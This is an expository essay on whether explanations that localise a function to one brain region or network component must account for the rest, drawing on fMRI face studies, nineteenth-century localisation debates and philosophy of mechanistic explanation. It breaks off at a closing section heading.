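# Must an explanation of one brain or network function account for every other region? Completeness in neuroscience and AI interpretability

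## The question and the concepts it needs

Neuroscientists often explain an ability by naming a part of the brain that carries it out. Similarly, researchers in AI interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, trace a behaviour to a small set of components inside a model. These explanations mention a few parts of a very large system and leave out the rest. People disagree about whether that is a fault, partly because they ask different questions about the rest.

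Face recognition is a well-studied case. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to assorted common objects. In follow-up tests on smaller groups, the patch also responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or human hands. The researchers concluded that the region is selectively involved in perceiving faces. But all of these comparisons concern one patch, and *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing* points out that they did not rule out a role for other structures.

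Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), studied the cortex around that patch. They scanned six people viewing faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense images, and recorded the pattern of response across the underside of the temporal lobe. They split each person's data in half and tested whether the pattern for, say, chairs in one half was more like the pattern for chairs in the other half than the pattern for shoes. It was in 96% of comparisons. When they excluded every point that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, which for faces meant excluding the face area, accuracy fell only to 94%. Even using only the region that responded most to faces, the researchers could identify the category being viewed 83% of the time.

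So cortex outside the face area carries information about whether a person is looking at a face. This alone is not evidence that the brain uses the information, and Haxby and colleagues admitted that their account left open how brain damage can impair face recognition selectively. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, replied with recordings from macaques, in which 97% of the visually responsive cells in face-selective patches responded selectively to faces. If the cells barely respond to chairs, they cannot carry much information about chairs. But this reply does not address what other areas do with faces. More recent work tends to accept both that the face area is critical and that other regions contribute, which is consistent because a critical region can be one of many involved. *Distinct Resting-State Connectomes for Face and Scene Perception Predict Individual Task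 Performance* treats the fusiform area as critical for recognising faces, and *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes face recognition as the work of a wide network in both hemispheres.

### What "explain every region" could mean

A critic who wants an explanation of face recognition to account for every other region could be asking for a description of what each of those regions does. More narrowly, the critic could want the explanation to include every region relevant to face recognition. The critic could also want researchers to provide evidence that the regions they left out make no difference to face recognition.

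The demand for a full description is by far the hardest to meet. Taken literally, it means that nobody could explain how people recognise faces without first describing hearing, balance and hunger. The demand for inclusion is easier, and researchers could meet it by luck if they named exactly the right regions without checking any others. The demand for evidence concerns what researchers are entitled to claim. An explanation that includes every relevant part and no irrelevant one meets a formal norm in the philosophy of science called explanatory completeness. It can meet this norm even if nobody has shown that it does.

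One can consistently reject the demand for a full description and still accept the demand for evidence. Suppose a surgeon could switch off a large piece of cortex for an hour, without knowing what it normally does, and the patient recognised faces as well as before. The surgeon still wouldn't know what the tissue does, but would have some evidence that face recognition doesn't require it.

Neuroscientists already use rules of thumb with this structure. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) proposes that the strongest sign of a region's engagement in language is a reliable response above baseline, similar in size to the region's response to its other tasks. A region whose response does not rise above baseline is a poor candidate for a critical computation, so researchers can set it aside without describing what it does. The rule is only as reliable as the link between a region's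 average activity and its contribution. The results of Haxby and colleagues give some reason for caution, because the weaker responses in their data also carried information.

### Parts, mechanisms and interventions

The phenomenon is the specific behaviour or capacity being explained. It is best stated as a contrast, such as why a person reports seeing a face rather than a house. A mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, which together produce the phenomenon. According to *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relevance to the phenomenon determines a mechanism's boundaries, so the phenomenon has to be identified before anyone can decide what belongs to the mechanism. Localisation means assigning a function to a particular place. The remainder is every part of the brain or network that the explanation does not mention.

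Those parts vary with the system and the level of detail. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own electrical pulses. A brain area is a region of tissue, containing many neurons, that researchers mark off by its anatomy or by what it responds to. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are set by training on examples. The units usually sit in layers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next. Most large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, also have several attention heads in each layer. For each word, an attention head calculates how much weight to give the words before it and brings in information from them accordingly.

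A part is relevant to a phenomenon if changing that part, with other things held fixed, can change the phenomenon. Without the contrast, this test counts too many things as relevant. Cutting off the brain's blood supply abolishes face recognition along with everything else, but a steady blood supply does not explain why someone sees a face rather than a house. It is a background condition, something the phenomenon needs but that does not explain its specific form. Whether a factor is a background condition depends on the question. If a doctor asks why a patient fainted rather than carried on reading, blood supply may be the whole answer.

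Brain-imaging researchers use a tool called a localiser, which contrasts two closely matched conditions and keeps the regions that respond more in one of them. To find regions involved in thinking about other minds, for instance, they compare stories in which someone holds a false belief with stories about a picture that contains false information. The method is now quick and routine. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes a 14-minute scan that finds regions for faces, scenes, bodies, speech, language and several other functions in a single person. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) and *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) apply the approach to language models. The stated rationale in the 2025 paper is that subtracting the activity common to both conditions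 leaves only what is relevant.

Whether it does depends on the phenomenon. Comparing the two kinds of story does not reveal the areas that handle print and grammar, because reading either kind uses them equally. Leaving those areas out is fine if the question is why a reader can follow false beliefs as well as false pictures, or one but not the other, but it is a serious omission if the question is how the reader understands the story at all.

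An intervention is an experimental change to one part, made to see what else changes. Ablation, the most drastic kind, removes a part or replaces its activity with an uninformative value. In a brain, experimenters can destroy tissue (a lesion) or temporarily suppress its activity (silencing). In an artificial network, they can set a unit's output to zero or to its average. Ablations are harder to interpret when there is redundancy, meaning that two or more parts can each do the job, so losing one changes little.

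A very small system has most of these features. It has three parts, A, B and C, and one output. The output is 1 if A, B or both work, and 0 if neither does. C does not affect the output.

### From Gall's organs to Lashley's rats

Arguments about the remainder are as old as localisation. Franz Josef Gall, who began lecturing on the subject around 1796, held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that a well-developed organ shows as a bump on the skull. According to the educational site Serendip, he matched unusual talents to unusual heads. If Gall was right about the organs, the remainder needed no separate investigation, because every other organ served its own faculty. But a correlation between a talent and a bump could not establish that tissue elsewhere played no part in the talent.

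Pierre Flourens, Gall's most persistent opponent, cut away brain tissue instead. When he sliced progressively through animals' cerebral hemispheres, perception, intellect and will declined together, and the decline depended on how much he removed rather than where. If enough tissue survived, the functions could return. In the translation given by LITFL's *Pierre Flourens*, "if one sensation comes back, all come back". The encyclopedia entry *Flourens, Pierre* likewise reports that the losses from limited ablations were partial and open to compensation, in which other parts change their activity and restore some of the lost function. Flourens concluded that the cerebrum works as a single organ for the higher faculties. Gall objected that the procedure "mutilates all the organs at once", and he had a point, because cutting through everything cannot distinguish one function spread across the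 whole cerebrum from many functions packed side by side.

By 1861 the debate in Paris had narrowed to speech. Ernest Auburtin argued that the faculty of articulate speech lies in the frontal lobes, and his opponents cited patients who could still talk despite deep frontal damage. According to Broca's *Remarks on the Seat of the Faculty of Articulated Language* (1861), Auburtin replied that the damage might have missed the crucial spot, and that only the destruction of all the frontal folds on both sides would count against him. This made his view hard to refute with patients who could still talk, but he promised to give it up if anyone produced a well-described case of speech loss with the frontal lobes intact.

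Paul Broca, a surgeon, soon had a patient to test it on. Leborgne had been unable to speak for 21 years, apart from the syllable "tan" and an occasional curse, though he understood almost everything said to him. For the first ten years loss of speech was his only symptom; then his right arm and later his right leg became paralysed. After Leborgne died, Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere. The disease had destroyed the rear half of the third frontal fold and part of the second, as well as a fold of the temporal lobe, the whole of the insula (a region buried beneath them) and part of the striate body deeper in. The brain weighed 987 grams, almost 400 below the average for men of 50, and Broca estimated that the missing tissue around the cavity accounted for only about 50 grams. He therefore had to infer where the disease had begun. He judged the third frontal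 fold the more probable origin because it had lost the most substance and the order of the symptoms fitted a lesion that started in the frontal lobe and spread to the striate body.

Broca was more careful than the later textbook story of a "language area" suggests. He called localisation in the frontal lobe extremely probable, but localisation in a single fold only possible. He also left most of the deep parts of Leborgne's brain unexamined, to preserve it for a museum. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* (Elimari and Lafargue, 2020) describes a modern reconstruction that laid Leborgne's lesion over an atlas of the brain's fibre tracts and found severe damage in those deep parts, to several tracts linking frontal, parietal and temporal regions. The paper attributes his loss of speech to broken connections in large networks rather than to the loss of one area.

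In the twentieth century Karl Lashley returned to something like Flourens's position, with more careful measurements. He trained rats on specific tasks and lesioned chosen areas of their cortex before or after the training (*Karl Lashley*). From the results he drew two principles: equipotentiality, that undamaged parts of the cortex can take over from damaged ones, and mass action, that performance of a complex function falls in proportion to the amount of damage. He still accepted some localisation. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he thought that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex. After 33 years of research he had not found where a memory is stored, and in 1950 he joked that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible" (*Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*).

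Elimari and Lafargue criticise strict localisation, but they also regard full equipotentiality as an error. Recovery after brain damage recruits only certain healthy tissue. It draws on areas next to the lesion, on a reorganisation of the damaged network, or on new areas that join the network, usually the matching area in the opposite hemisphere.

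## Philosophical arguments about which parts an explanation must include

If only some healthy tissue can take over a lost function, then parts of the brain differ in what they contribute to an ability, and anyone explaining that ability needs a rule for sorting them. Most recent proposals come from the new mechanists, philosophers who hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) compares several of their definitions of a mechanism and finds that they differ more in wording than in substance. The harder questions are how researchers can tell which parts belong to a mechanism and how many of those parts an explanation must mention.

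### Craver's mutual manipulability test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed the best-known rule for deciding which parts an explanation must include. The rule concerns constitutive relevance, the relation between a mechanism's working parts and what the mechanism does. An earlier cause can matter without being one of these parts. For example, a loud bang explains why someone jumped, but it is not part of the mechanism for jumping, unlike the neurons that carried the signal from ear to leg.

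According to Craver, a component's activity is constitutively relevant to what a system does if the component is part of the system, changing the component's activity can change what the system does, and changing what the system does can change the component's activity. He called this test mutual manipulability. Both effects must be possible under the conditions that the explanation concerns, so researchers can't include a region in the mechanism for everyday face recognition just because it disrupts recognition during a seizure.

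Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the experiments behind the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. A sensory neuron called ALML responds to the touch. An experimenter can disable ALML, tap the worm's head and see whether the worm still reverses, or stimulate ALML directly and see whether the worm reverses without a tap. Both experiments are bottom-up, because the experimenter changes a part and observes the whole. In a top-down experiment, the experimenter taps the head of an intact worm and records from ALML while the worm backs away.

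Experiments in each direction rule out something that experiments in the other would not. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a cognitive task, so it responds to a top-down experiment, but preventing the rise does not stop people performing the task. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes a passage in which Craver excludes blood-flow changes from the mechanism for that reason. Stopping the heart would stop someone completing a word from its first letters, but giving people words to complete barely changes their heartbeat, and Craver treats the heartbeat as a background condition.

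He also held that an explanation can leave out a component as irrelevant if researchers can neither change the phenomenon by changing the component nor change the component by changing the phenomenon. If they can do only one of these, it remains undecided whether the component is relevant.

In the three-part system described earlier, the output is 1 if A, B or both work. If running the system activates A and B but not C, then A passes the top-down test but fails the bottom-up one, because B still produces the output when A is removed. C fails both tests and is irrelevant. But if C also became active whenever the system ran, still without affecting the output, its results would match A's. An experimenter who removes one part at a time therefore cannot distinguish a redundant part from an active part that has no effect. Removing parts in pairs does distinguish them, since the output stops without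 A and B but continues without A and C.

As with A and the active C, Craver's own rule does not settle whether to include blood flow. He could exclude it only by assuming that nothing else compensated when experimenters prevented its rise. That assumption is probably safe for blood flow, but much less safe for a patch of cortex with a matching patch in the other hemisphere.

### Whether anyone can change a whole without changing its parts

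A more basic objection concerns the top-down half of the test. Craver borrowed his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention to test whether one thing affects another may change the second only by changing the first. If a drug speeds up the heart and also causes anxiety directly, giving people the drug cannot show that a fast heartbeat makes them anxious.

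Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no intervention on a whole can meet this standard with respect to its parts. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, their tissue collapses and the leaves move. The movement cannot change unless something in those cells changes too. So a touch causes the potassium release and the movement along different routes, rather than causing the release by way of the movement, and the same is true of anything else that makes the leaves move. If mutual manipulability is a requirement for being a component, then mechanisms have no components.

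Philosophers have proposed several solutions, each with a drawback. Bert Leuridan accepted that wholes and their parts cause each other. This gives every mechanism instantaneous causal loops between its behaviour and that of its parts, and most mechanists reject it. Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention may change a whole and its parts together. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the relaxed definition still makes the leaf movement a cause of the potassium release, which mechanists wanted to avoid. They add the condition that one thing causes another only if some possible intervention changes the first strictly before the second changes. The leaves and their cells change together, so under this condition neither causes the other.

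That makes the test consistent but weakens the evidence it provides. Every top-down experiment is now what philosophers call fat-handed, meaning that one intervention changes the whole and the part at once. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, accepts this view of such experiments. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that if an experimenter changes two things directly, their changing together is no evidence that one is made up of the other. They argue instead that if researchers keep finding new causes of the leaf movement, and every one also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that the movement consists in what the cells do. This inference is inductive, so the next cause researchers find could overturn it.

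Craver and his co-authors reply that experimenters never intervene on a whole. An experimenter who taps the worm's head changes the input to a process, then measures ALML's activity partway through and the reversal at the end. Each experiment tests ordinary cause and effect between stages of the process, and together the experiments place the neuron causally between touch and reversal. The new version, which they call matched interlevel experiments, requires positive results from disabling the part, stimulating it and recording from it. It also requires the activity in these experiments to match in kind and overlap in amount. If a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, making it fire steadily 80 times a second is a different kind of activity. Stimulation extreme enough to kill ALML fails the requirement about amount, because brushing the worm with a hair never has that effect.

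Craver and colleagues present these results as sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a part belongs. They describe two kinds of component that their test misses, redundant parts and fixed structures. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one usually has no visible effect on that concentration. A bicycle's bottom bracket is a fixed structure that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without the bracket, pedalling would not move the bicycle, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change it.

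This is a large concession on the question of which regions an explanation can leave out. Baumgartner and Casini object that a test that gives only a sufficient condition for relevance can never rule anything out. A region that fails it may be redundant, a fixed structure, or unrelated to the phenomenon. Craver had originally wanted to judge explanations by whether they mention all and only the relevant components. The revised test can confirm that a listed part is relevant, but it cannot confirm that the list is complete, because that requires showing that the unlisted parts are irrelevant.

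They also deny that the revised test is sufficient, at least if a part has to transmit influence from input to output in order to belong. Their counterexample is an imaginary system with three background states. In every state, the input switches on a relay. A second part sits alongside the relay, and the states differ as follows:

- In state 1 the second part is always on, and the output requires both it and the relay. Disabling it therefore abolishes the output.
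- In state 2 the second part is off unless someone stimulates it, and stimulating it is enough to produce the output.
- In state 3 the input switches the second part on, but the output depends only on the relay.

An experimenter who disabled the part in state 1, stimulated it in state 2 and recorded from it in state 3 would get three positive results, even though the input does not affect the output through that part in any state. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background stable and blocking the relay while testing the other route. The problem matters in practice because neuroscientists often combine results from anaesthetised and awake animals, whose brains are in very different background states.

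Baumgartner and Casini's theory, called No De-Coupling, bases its definition of constitution on repeated failures to change a phenomenon without changing its parts. A set of a system's parts constitutes a phenomenon if every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set, if no part in the set is superfluous to this, and if both conditions still hold however many further causes researchers examine. One attraction of the definition is that it describes what would count as evidence of an omission. If someone found a way to change face recognition without changing any region on a list of its constituents, the list would be inadequate. But a list can meet the conditions and still omit a part. Baumgartner and Casini count both kidneys as constituents of blood regulation but allow that the two may belong to different minimal sets, so a set containing only one kidney could meet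 all the conditions.

### All and only the relevant factors

In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan defined a complete explanation, which they called Salmon-complete after Wesley Salmon, who held that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world. A Salmon-complete explanation of what a mechanism does includes all and only the factors that are constitutively relevant to P rather than P′, where P is what happened and P′ is a stated alternative. Which factors the explanation must include therefore depends heavily on the alternative chosen.

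Imagine a volunteer who has to press a button with her left hand when she sees a face and with her right hand when she sees a house. She sees a photograph of a face and presses with her left hand.

If the question is why she used her left hand rather than her right, the relevant parts include those in her visual system that distinguish faces from houses, those that hold the rule linking faces to the left hand, and the motor areas that select and drive the hand. The brainstem nuclei that keep her awake are not relevant, provided that they support both responses equally. If the question is why she pressed a button at all rather than dozing off, the brainstem nuclei are central. The regions that distinguish faces from houses are then irrelevant, because she would have pressed a button for a house as well. If the question is why she took half a second rather than a third of a second, almost all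 of these parts could matter, since a delay at any stage can slow the response.

Her auditory cortex seems unrelated to all three contrasts, but only because the room was quiet. If someone had been whispering the answers, it could belong in the explanation of why she chose her left hand.

The same region can therefore be essential to one complete explanation and absent from another, even though both concern the same brain at the same moment. A researcher who asks only about left and right doesn't have to explain wakefulness. But the contrast only defines what would make a region unrelated. The researcher still needs evidence that the brainstem nuclei support both responses equally, or has to leave that as an assumption.

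The contrast also helps decide whether the bicycle bracket belongs in an explanation. Baumgartner and Casini argue that if fixed structures count as components merely because the process depends on them, then so do gravity, temperature and oxygen, which would make the idea of a component nearly trivial. But if the question is why pedalling moves this bicycle and not the one with the missing bracket, the bracket belongs in the answer and gravity does not, because gravity acts on both bicycles. If the question is why the bicycle moves when its rider pedals rather than when she rests, the bracket does not belong in the answer, because it is in place either way.

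Treating the phenomenon itself as a contrast, however, causes two problems. First, the volunteer pressed with her left hand, and "left rather than right" is not a further event with its own place and duration. It is odd to say that neurons make up this contrast in the way that they make up the press. Second, she could have done countless other things, and if each alternative defines a different phenomenon with its own set of relevant parts, her single movement had countless mechanisms.

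A third difficulty affects philosophers who, like Craver, count the mechanism in the world as the explanation. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein contrasts this "ontic" view with the "epistemic" view that explanations are answers people give to questions. A mechanism includes all of its own parts, so if the mechanism is itself the explanation, every explanation is complete, and completeness cannot separate good explanations from bad ones.

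Treating the contrast as part of the question rather than the phenomenon eases all three problems. The volunteer's brain then contains one mechanism for pressing with the left hand, and would have contained a somewhat different one if she had pressed with the right. Completeness is a property of the answer to the contrastive question, and a complete answer describes the relevant differences between the two mechanisms. Researchers could measure how far a proposed list of components is from the right one by counting the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

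None of this settles how far down the explanation should go. The activity of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is relevant to how people remember places, but the quarks inside the hippocampus are not. The cutoff for relevance lies somewhere between these two levels, and this example alone does not show where.

### Whether more details make a better explanation

Critics have suspected that mechanists want explanations to include everything. According to Hochstein, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta called the position she opposed "the More Detail the Better". She objected to Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts and causes in the mechanism.

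Mechanists reply that they never required every detail. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) describe a minimum requirement that a model of how something works must reveal at least something about its inner workings, rather than just redescribe its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons for leaving things out. But he and Kaplan maintain that, other things being equal, a model that includes more of the relevant details explains more.

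Some explanations don't need to mention internal parts. In an example from Siegel and Craver, a girl heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It helps to explain the pop without mentioning molecules, because raising the temperature is a way of changing the volume. But an explanation of why gases obey this law has to mention molecules. In neuroscience, too, what an explanation must include depends on the question. A sudden noise may fully explain why a rat froze at that moment rather than a minute earlier, even though it doesn't explain how the rat's brain produces freezing.

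The disagreement is about whether leaving out *relevant* details can ever improve an explanation or only makes it easier to use.

Arnon Levy's main case is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It includes an equation for the current that potassium ions carry across a neuron's membrane:

*I* = *g* × *n*⁴ × (*V* − *E*)

Here *g* is the greatest possible potassium conductance, *V* is the membrane voltage and *E* is the voltage at which the potassium current is zero. The variable *n* changes with voltage and time. In the modern interpretation, each potassium channel has four gates, *n* is the chance that a gate is open, and *n*⁴ is the share of channels that are fully open. Levy argues that the model explains by aggregation. The current through the whole membrane depends on how many channels are open, not on which ones, so describing each channel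 would add nothing to the explanation.

Craver reads the same history differently. Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that their equations were not an explanation, and Craver thinks the model became part of one only as later researchers discovered the details of the mechanism. His position is still closer to Levy's than it looks, since Levy can grant that the existence of channels matters, and Craver can grant that it makes no difference which of two identical channels is open. Siegel and Craver report that Levy accepts their basic principle, that an explanatory model must describe a relevant cause or a relevant part of the mechanism, although he allows for other ways of gaining understanding.

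Chirimuuta argues that a model can explain without breaking any mechanism into parts. She considers computations that recur in many parts of the brain, such as normalisation, in which a neuron's response to its own input is divided by the summed activity of a surrounding group of neurons. Different circuits can carry out this division. On her account, a model of normalisation explains why neurons respond as they do by showing that the arrangement encodes information efficiently. According to Hochstein, Craver and Kaplan reply that such models do describe mechanisms, but abstractly, and that leaving out essential details limits what they can explain.

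Much of this conflict disappears once each side specifies the contrast it wants explained. If the question is why a neuron's response levels off rather than continuing to rise, the explanation must include the cells that suppress it. The wiring of one area doesn't help much to explain why so many brain areas use normalisation rather than another computation, which requires knowing what normalisation is useful for. Even the sparse model includes some information about other neurons, because it divides by a sum that represents the influence of many of them. Reducing them to one number is legitimate only if nothing about them matters except what they add to the sum, which experimenters can check.

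Other critics doubt that the relevant factors are always parts. Hochstein describes Michael Silberstein's argument that features of the brain's network as a whole constrain what the brain can do, and that these features are partly independent of the details of the wiring. If he is right, a list could include every relevant region and still omit a relevant fact about how they are connected. Mechanists can accommodate some of this, since they count organisation as part of a mechanism. Silberstein worries that if they accommodate all of it, the word "mechanism" will cover any explanation.

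### Must an explanation show that its omissions are harmless?

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), add a requirement that neither side in this dispute had made. They discuss a computer model of a fluid in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few simple rules. Real fluids don't work this way, but averaging over many of the model's particles reproduces the large-scale flow of real fluids, including how fluid in a pipe moves fastest at the centre and slowest at the walls.

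Batterman and Rice think that an explanation of why the model works must show that the details it omits are irrelevant. The model and the fluid share several features. In both, particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve momentum, and no direction is special. But on Batterman and Rice's view, listing these features does not explain why they suffice, or why all the differences between grid particles and water molecules make no difference to the flow. Physicists can sometimes explain this by averaging repeatedly over small-scale detail and showing that a large class of systems, however different in their details, behave alike on a large scale.

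This would be a severe demand on explanations of the brain. An account of face recognition that mentioned three regions would not count as an explanation until someone had shown why the other regions make no difference.

In a 2015 reply, Marc Lange objected that belonging to the same class is a symmetrical relation, so it cannot explain why the grid model helps to explain the fluid but the fluid does not explain the model. He also argued that the account risks reducing to the one it was meant to replace, because the systems' shared features are what put them in the class. He denied that an explanation must also explain why the details it omits are irrelevant. A good explanation of why the water in a pipe flows fastest at the centre need not explain why oil shows the same pattern despite its different molecules.

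Lange's last point is persuasive about what an explanation has to contain. If auditory cortex makes no difference to which button the volunteer presses, an explanation that leaves it out lacks nothing, even if no one has proved it irrelevant. But researchers who claim that their explanation is complete are claiming that the omitted regions make no difference, so they need the kind of support that Batterman and Rice describe.

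Leaving out details is also harder to justify for a brain than for a fluid. Hochstein notes that rearranging a fluid's molecules doesn't change how it flows, whereas swapping the ion channels at a synapse for the neurotransmitters would stop transmission. A physicist can justify ignoring the details of a vast number of molecules with one argument because the molecules are so alike. Brain regions differ in their connections and activities, so an argument for leaving out one region may not apply to another.

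### Baetu's problem of the missing part

In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015), Tudor Baetu observes that philosophers ask a mechanistic explanation to include all the relevant components, activities, properties and organisation, and to be continuous, so that each stage leads to the next, but that they do not say how anyone could demonstrate that an explanation meets this standard.

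Interventions alone cannot show that an explanation lists every part that produces a phenomenon. A successful intervention is evidence that the part in question is involved, but even a hundred successful interventions on different parts leave open whether there is another. This is because researchers intervene on a living cell or animal in which every unlisted part is still doing whatever it normally does. Suppose that an output requires both part A and an unlisted part D. Removing A abolishes the output and restoring A brings it back, but the same would happen if A produced the output alone. The danger is explanatory leakage, in which parts outside the explanation help produce the phenomenon without the experiments revealing it.

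Baetu proposes removing the unlisted parts, which is usually possible only in a mathematical model. Researchers build a model containing only the listed components, with the properties and organisation that the explanation attributes to them, so no omitted part can contribute to the result. They then simulate the model over time and compare its behaviour quantitatively with the real behaviour. If the simulation fails to reproduce the phenomenon, either the list is missing something or the description of the listed parts is wrong.

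His example is NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes during inflammation. In a resting cell, inhibitor proteins keep it out of the nucleus, where the genes are. An inflammatory signal makes the cell destroy the inhibitors, so NF-κB enters the nucleus. One of the genes it switches on produces an inhibitor called IκBα, which moves NF-κB out again. A verbal description of this loop seems to explain why the response begins and ends.

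In a model with IκBα as the only inhibitor, NF-κB keeps moving in and out of the nucleus in large swings for as long as the signal lasts. In normal cells the swings are much weaker and the response settles down, so the explanation was missing something that damps the swings. The model that Hoffmann, Levchenko, Scott and Baltimore published in 2002 included two further inhibitors, IκBβ and IκBε, which respond more slowly and damp the swings. When they studied cells engineered to lack these two inhibitors, the large swings appeared.

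A mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong with a model, though it does not identify the missing part. A good fit is weaker evidence that the model is correct. According to Baetu, a successful simulation shows that the listed components could form a mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The real system may use a different mechanism. In the three-part system, a model containing only A reproduces the normal output perfectly but omits B, which could produce it equally well. A model containing A, B and C fits just as well but includes C, which does nothing.

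The fit also covers only the conditions that researchers have tried. IκBβ and IκBε matter most when the signal is prolonged, so someone who had compared the one-inhibitor model with cells only after brief signals might have found little wrong with it. A missing part shows up as a mismatch when researchers measure each component's properties independently, but if they adjust unknown values until the simulation matches, the adjustments can compensate for the missing part. This is especially likely in large brain simulations, which contain many values that nobody has measured.

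A model of a single brain region also needs an input, and modellers often supply activity recorded from the regions that project to it. If those regions have already performed part of the computation, such as separating faces from houses, the model will reproduce the right output, but its success will reveal little about how much the modelled region contributes.

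## Whether assigning a function to a brain area explains it

Few claims about brain areas come with the kind of simulation that Baetu recommends. Most just link an ability to a place, as when researchers say that a patch of the fusiform gyrus is for recognising faces. Some critics doubt that such a claim explains the ability even in part.

### A place is not a process

In 1999 the philosopher Jerry Fodor complained in the London Review of Books that he couldn't see why anyone cared where in the brain things happen. He accepted the imaging results for the sake of argument and asked what anyone learns from them. He compared the brain to a car engine. Part of understanding an engine is knowing that the carburettor mixes air into the petrol, but knowing where the carburettor is doesn't help unless someone plans to remove it. Everyone already knew that speech depends on something in the brain,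 and Fodor could think of no question about language whose answer depended on the exact location.

Fodor conceded that it matters *whether* functions have their own places, because a brain that does different tasks in different places may well do them in different ways. If almost any tissue can do almost anything, he reasoned, different kinds of thinking probably share their mechanisms. He also granted that surgeons need to know which areas support language so that they don't remove them. De Brigard and Gessell, in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, group Fodor with Max Coltheart and William Uttal as sceptics about matching mental functions to brain structures, but in his essay Fodor questions whether this matching is worthwhile more than whether it is possible.

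One reader, Graham Kemp, replied that the carburettor's location is uninformative by itself, but that discovering its connection to the inlet port would help. This is a good answer, because an area's connections limit what it could be doing. But it makes location useful only when combined with facts about other parts. Another reader, Steven Rose, warned that activity during thoughts about teapots reveals only "part of a system" for thinking about them.

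Names such as "face area" can hide the problem. The patch is named for its response to faces, so explaining that response by calling the patch the face area only repeats the finding. The name does help answer questions about location, such as why a stroke in one spot rather than another might leave someone unable to recognise faces, but it doesn't explain how people tell one face from another.

### Why no area is for the tennis forehand

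Petersen and Fiez wrote in 1993 that "there is no tennis forehand area in the brain". Hardly anyone disagrees, but it is harder to say why there isn't one. A forehand might be too specific, too arbitrary, or too remote from anything that natural selection favoured. In *Localization and Intrinsic Function* (2013), Rathkopf finds something right in each of these answers but prefers the explanation that a forehand is a behavioural task, and no brain area has a behavioural task as its principal function.

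Rathkopf calls a function task-bound if describing it requires mentioning an experimental task and researchers assign it to an anatomically defined area. Researchers have assigned many such functions to the hippocampus. In 1984 Nestor Schmajuk listed 20 theories of what it does, and others have appeared since. Rathkopf thinks that each theory fits one family of experiments. For example, rats need the hippocampus to remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water, which suggests that it stores a map. Experimenters can always invent another task, so the list of functions has no natural end. The possibility of a missing function is a different problem from the one that worried Baetu, which was that a list of the parts behind one function might be missing a part.

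Rathkopf argues only that task-bound functions cannot explain why an area has the structure it has. He sets aside whether they help to explain how the brain performs the task. For comparison, he describes myelin, the fatty sheath around some nerve fibres. In 1949 Huxley and Stämpfli showed that the sheath and its regular gaps speed up electrical signals, which explained why the sheath has gaps and why it is made of insulating material. Assigning twenty separate tasks to the hippocampus does not similarly explain its unusual layers.

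His alternative is to describe an area's intrinsic function without mentioning behaviour. Such a description takes the form "area A transforms signal S in manner W", where W is ideally a mathematical function. An area could perform the same transformation across many tasks and at rest. Rest matters because, by Marcus Raichle's figures, the resting brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and even demanding activity raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%.

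One theory that Rathkopf likes treats the hippocampus as an "associator of last resort", which links input patterns too dissimilar for other regions to connect. The theory mentions no task, but it depends on other regions because the hippocampus is a last resort only relative to what they can do. Rathkopf also allows researchers to identify S partly by where the signal comes from and which site uses the result. An intrinsic function in his sense is therefore independent of behaviour but still depends on other regions.

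### Localisation as a research strategy

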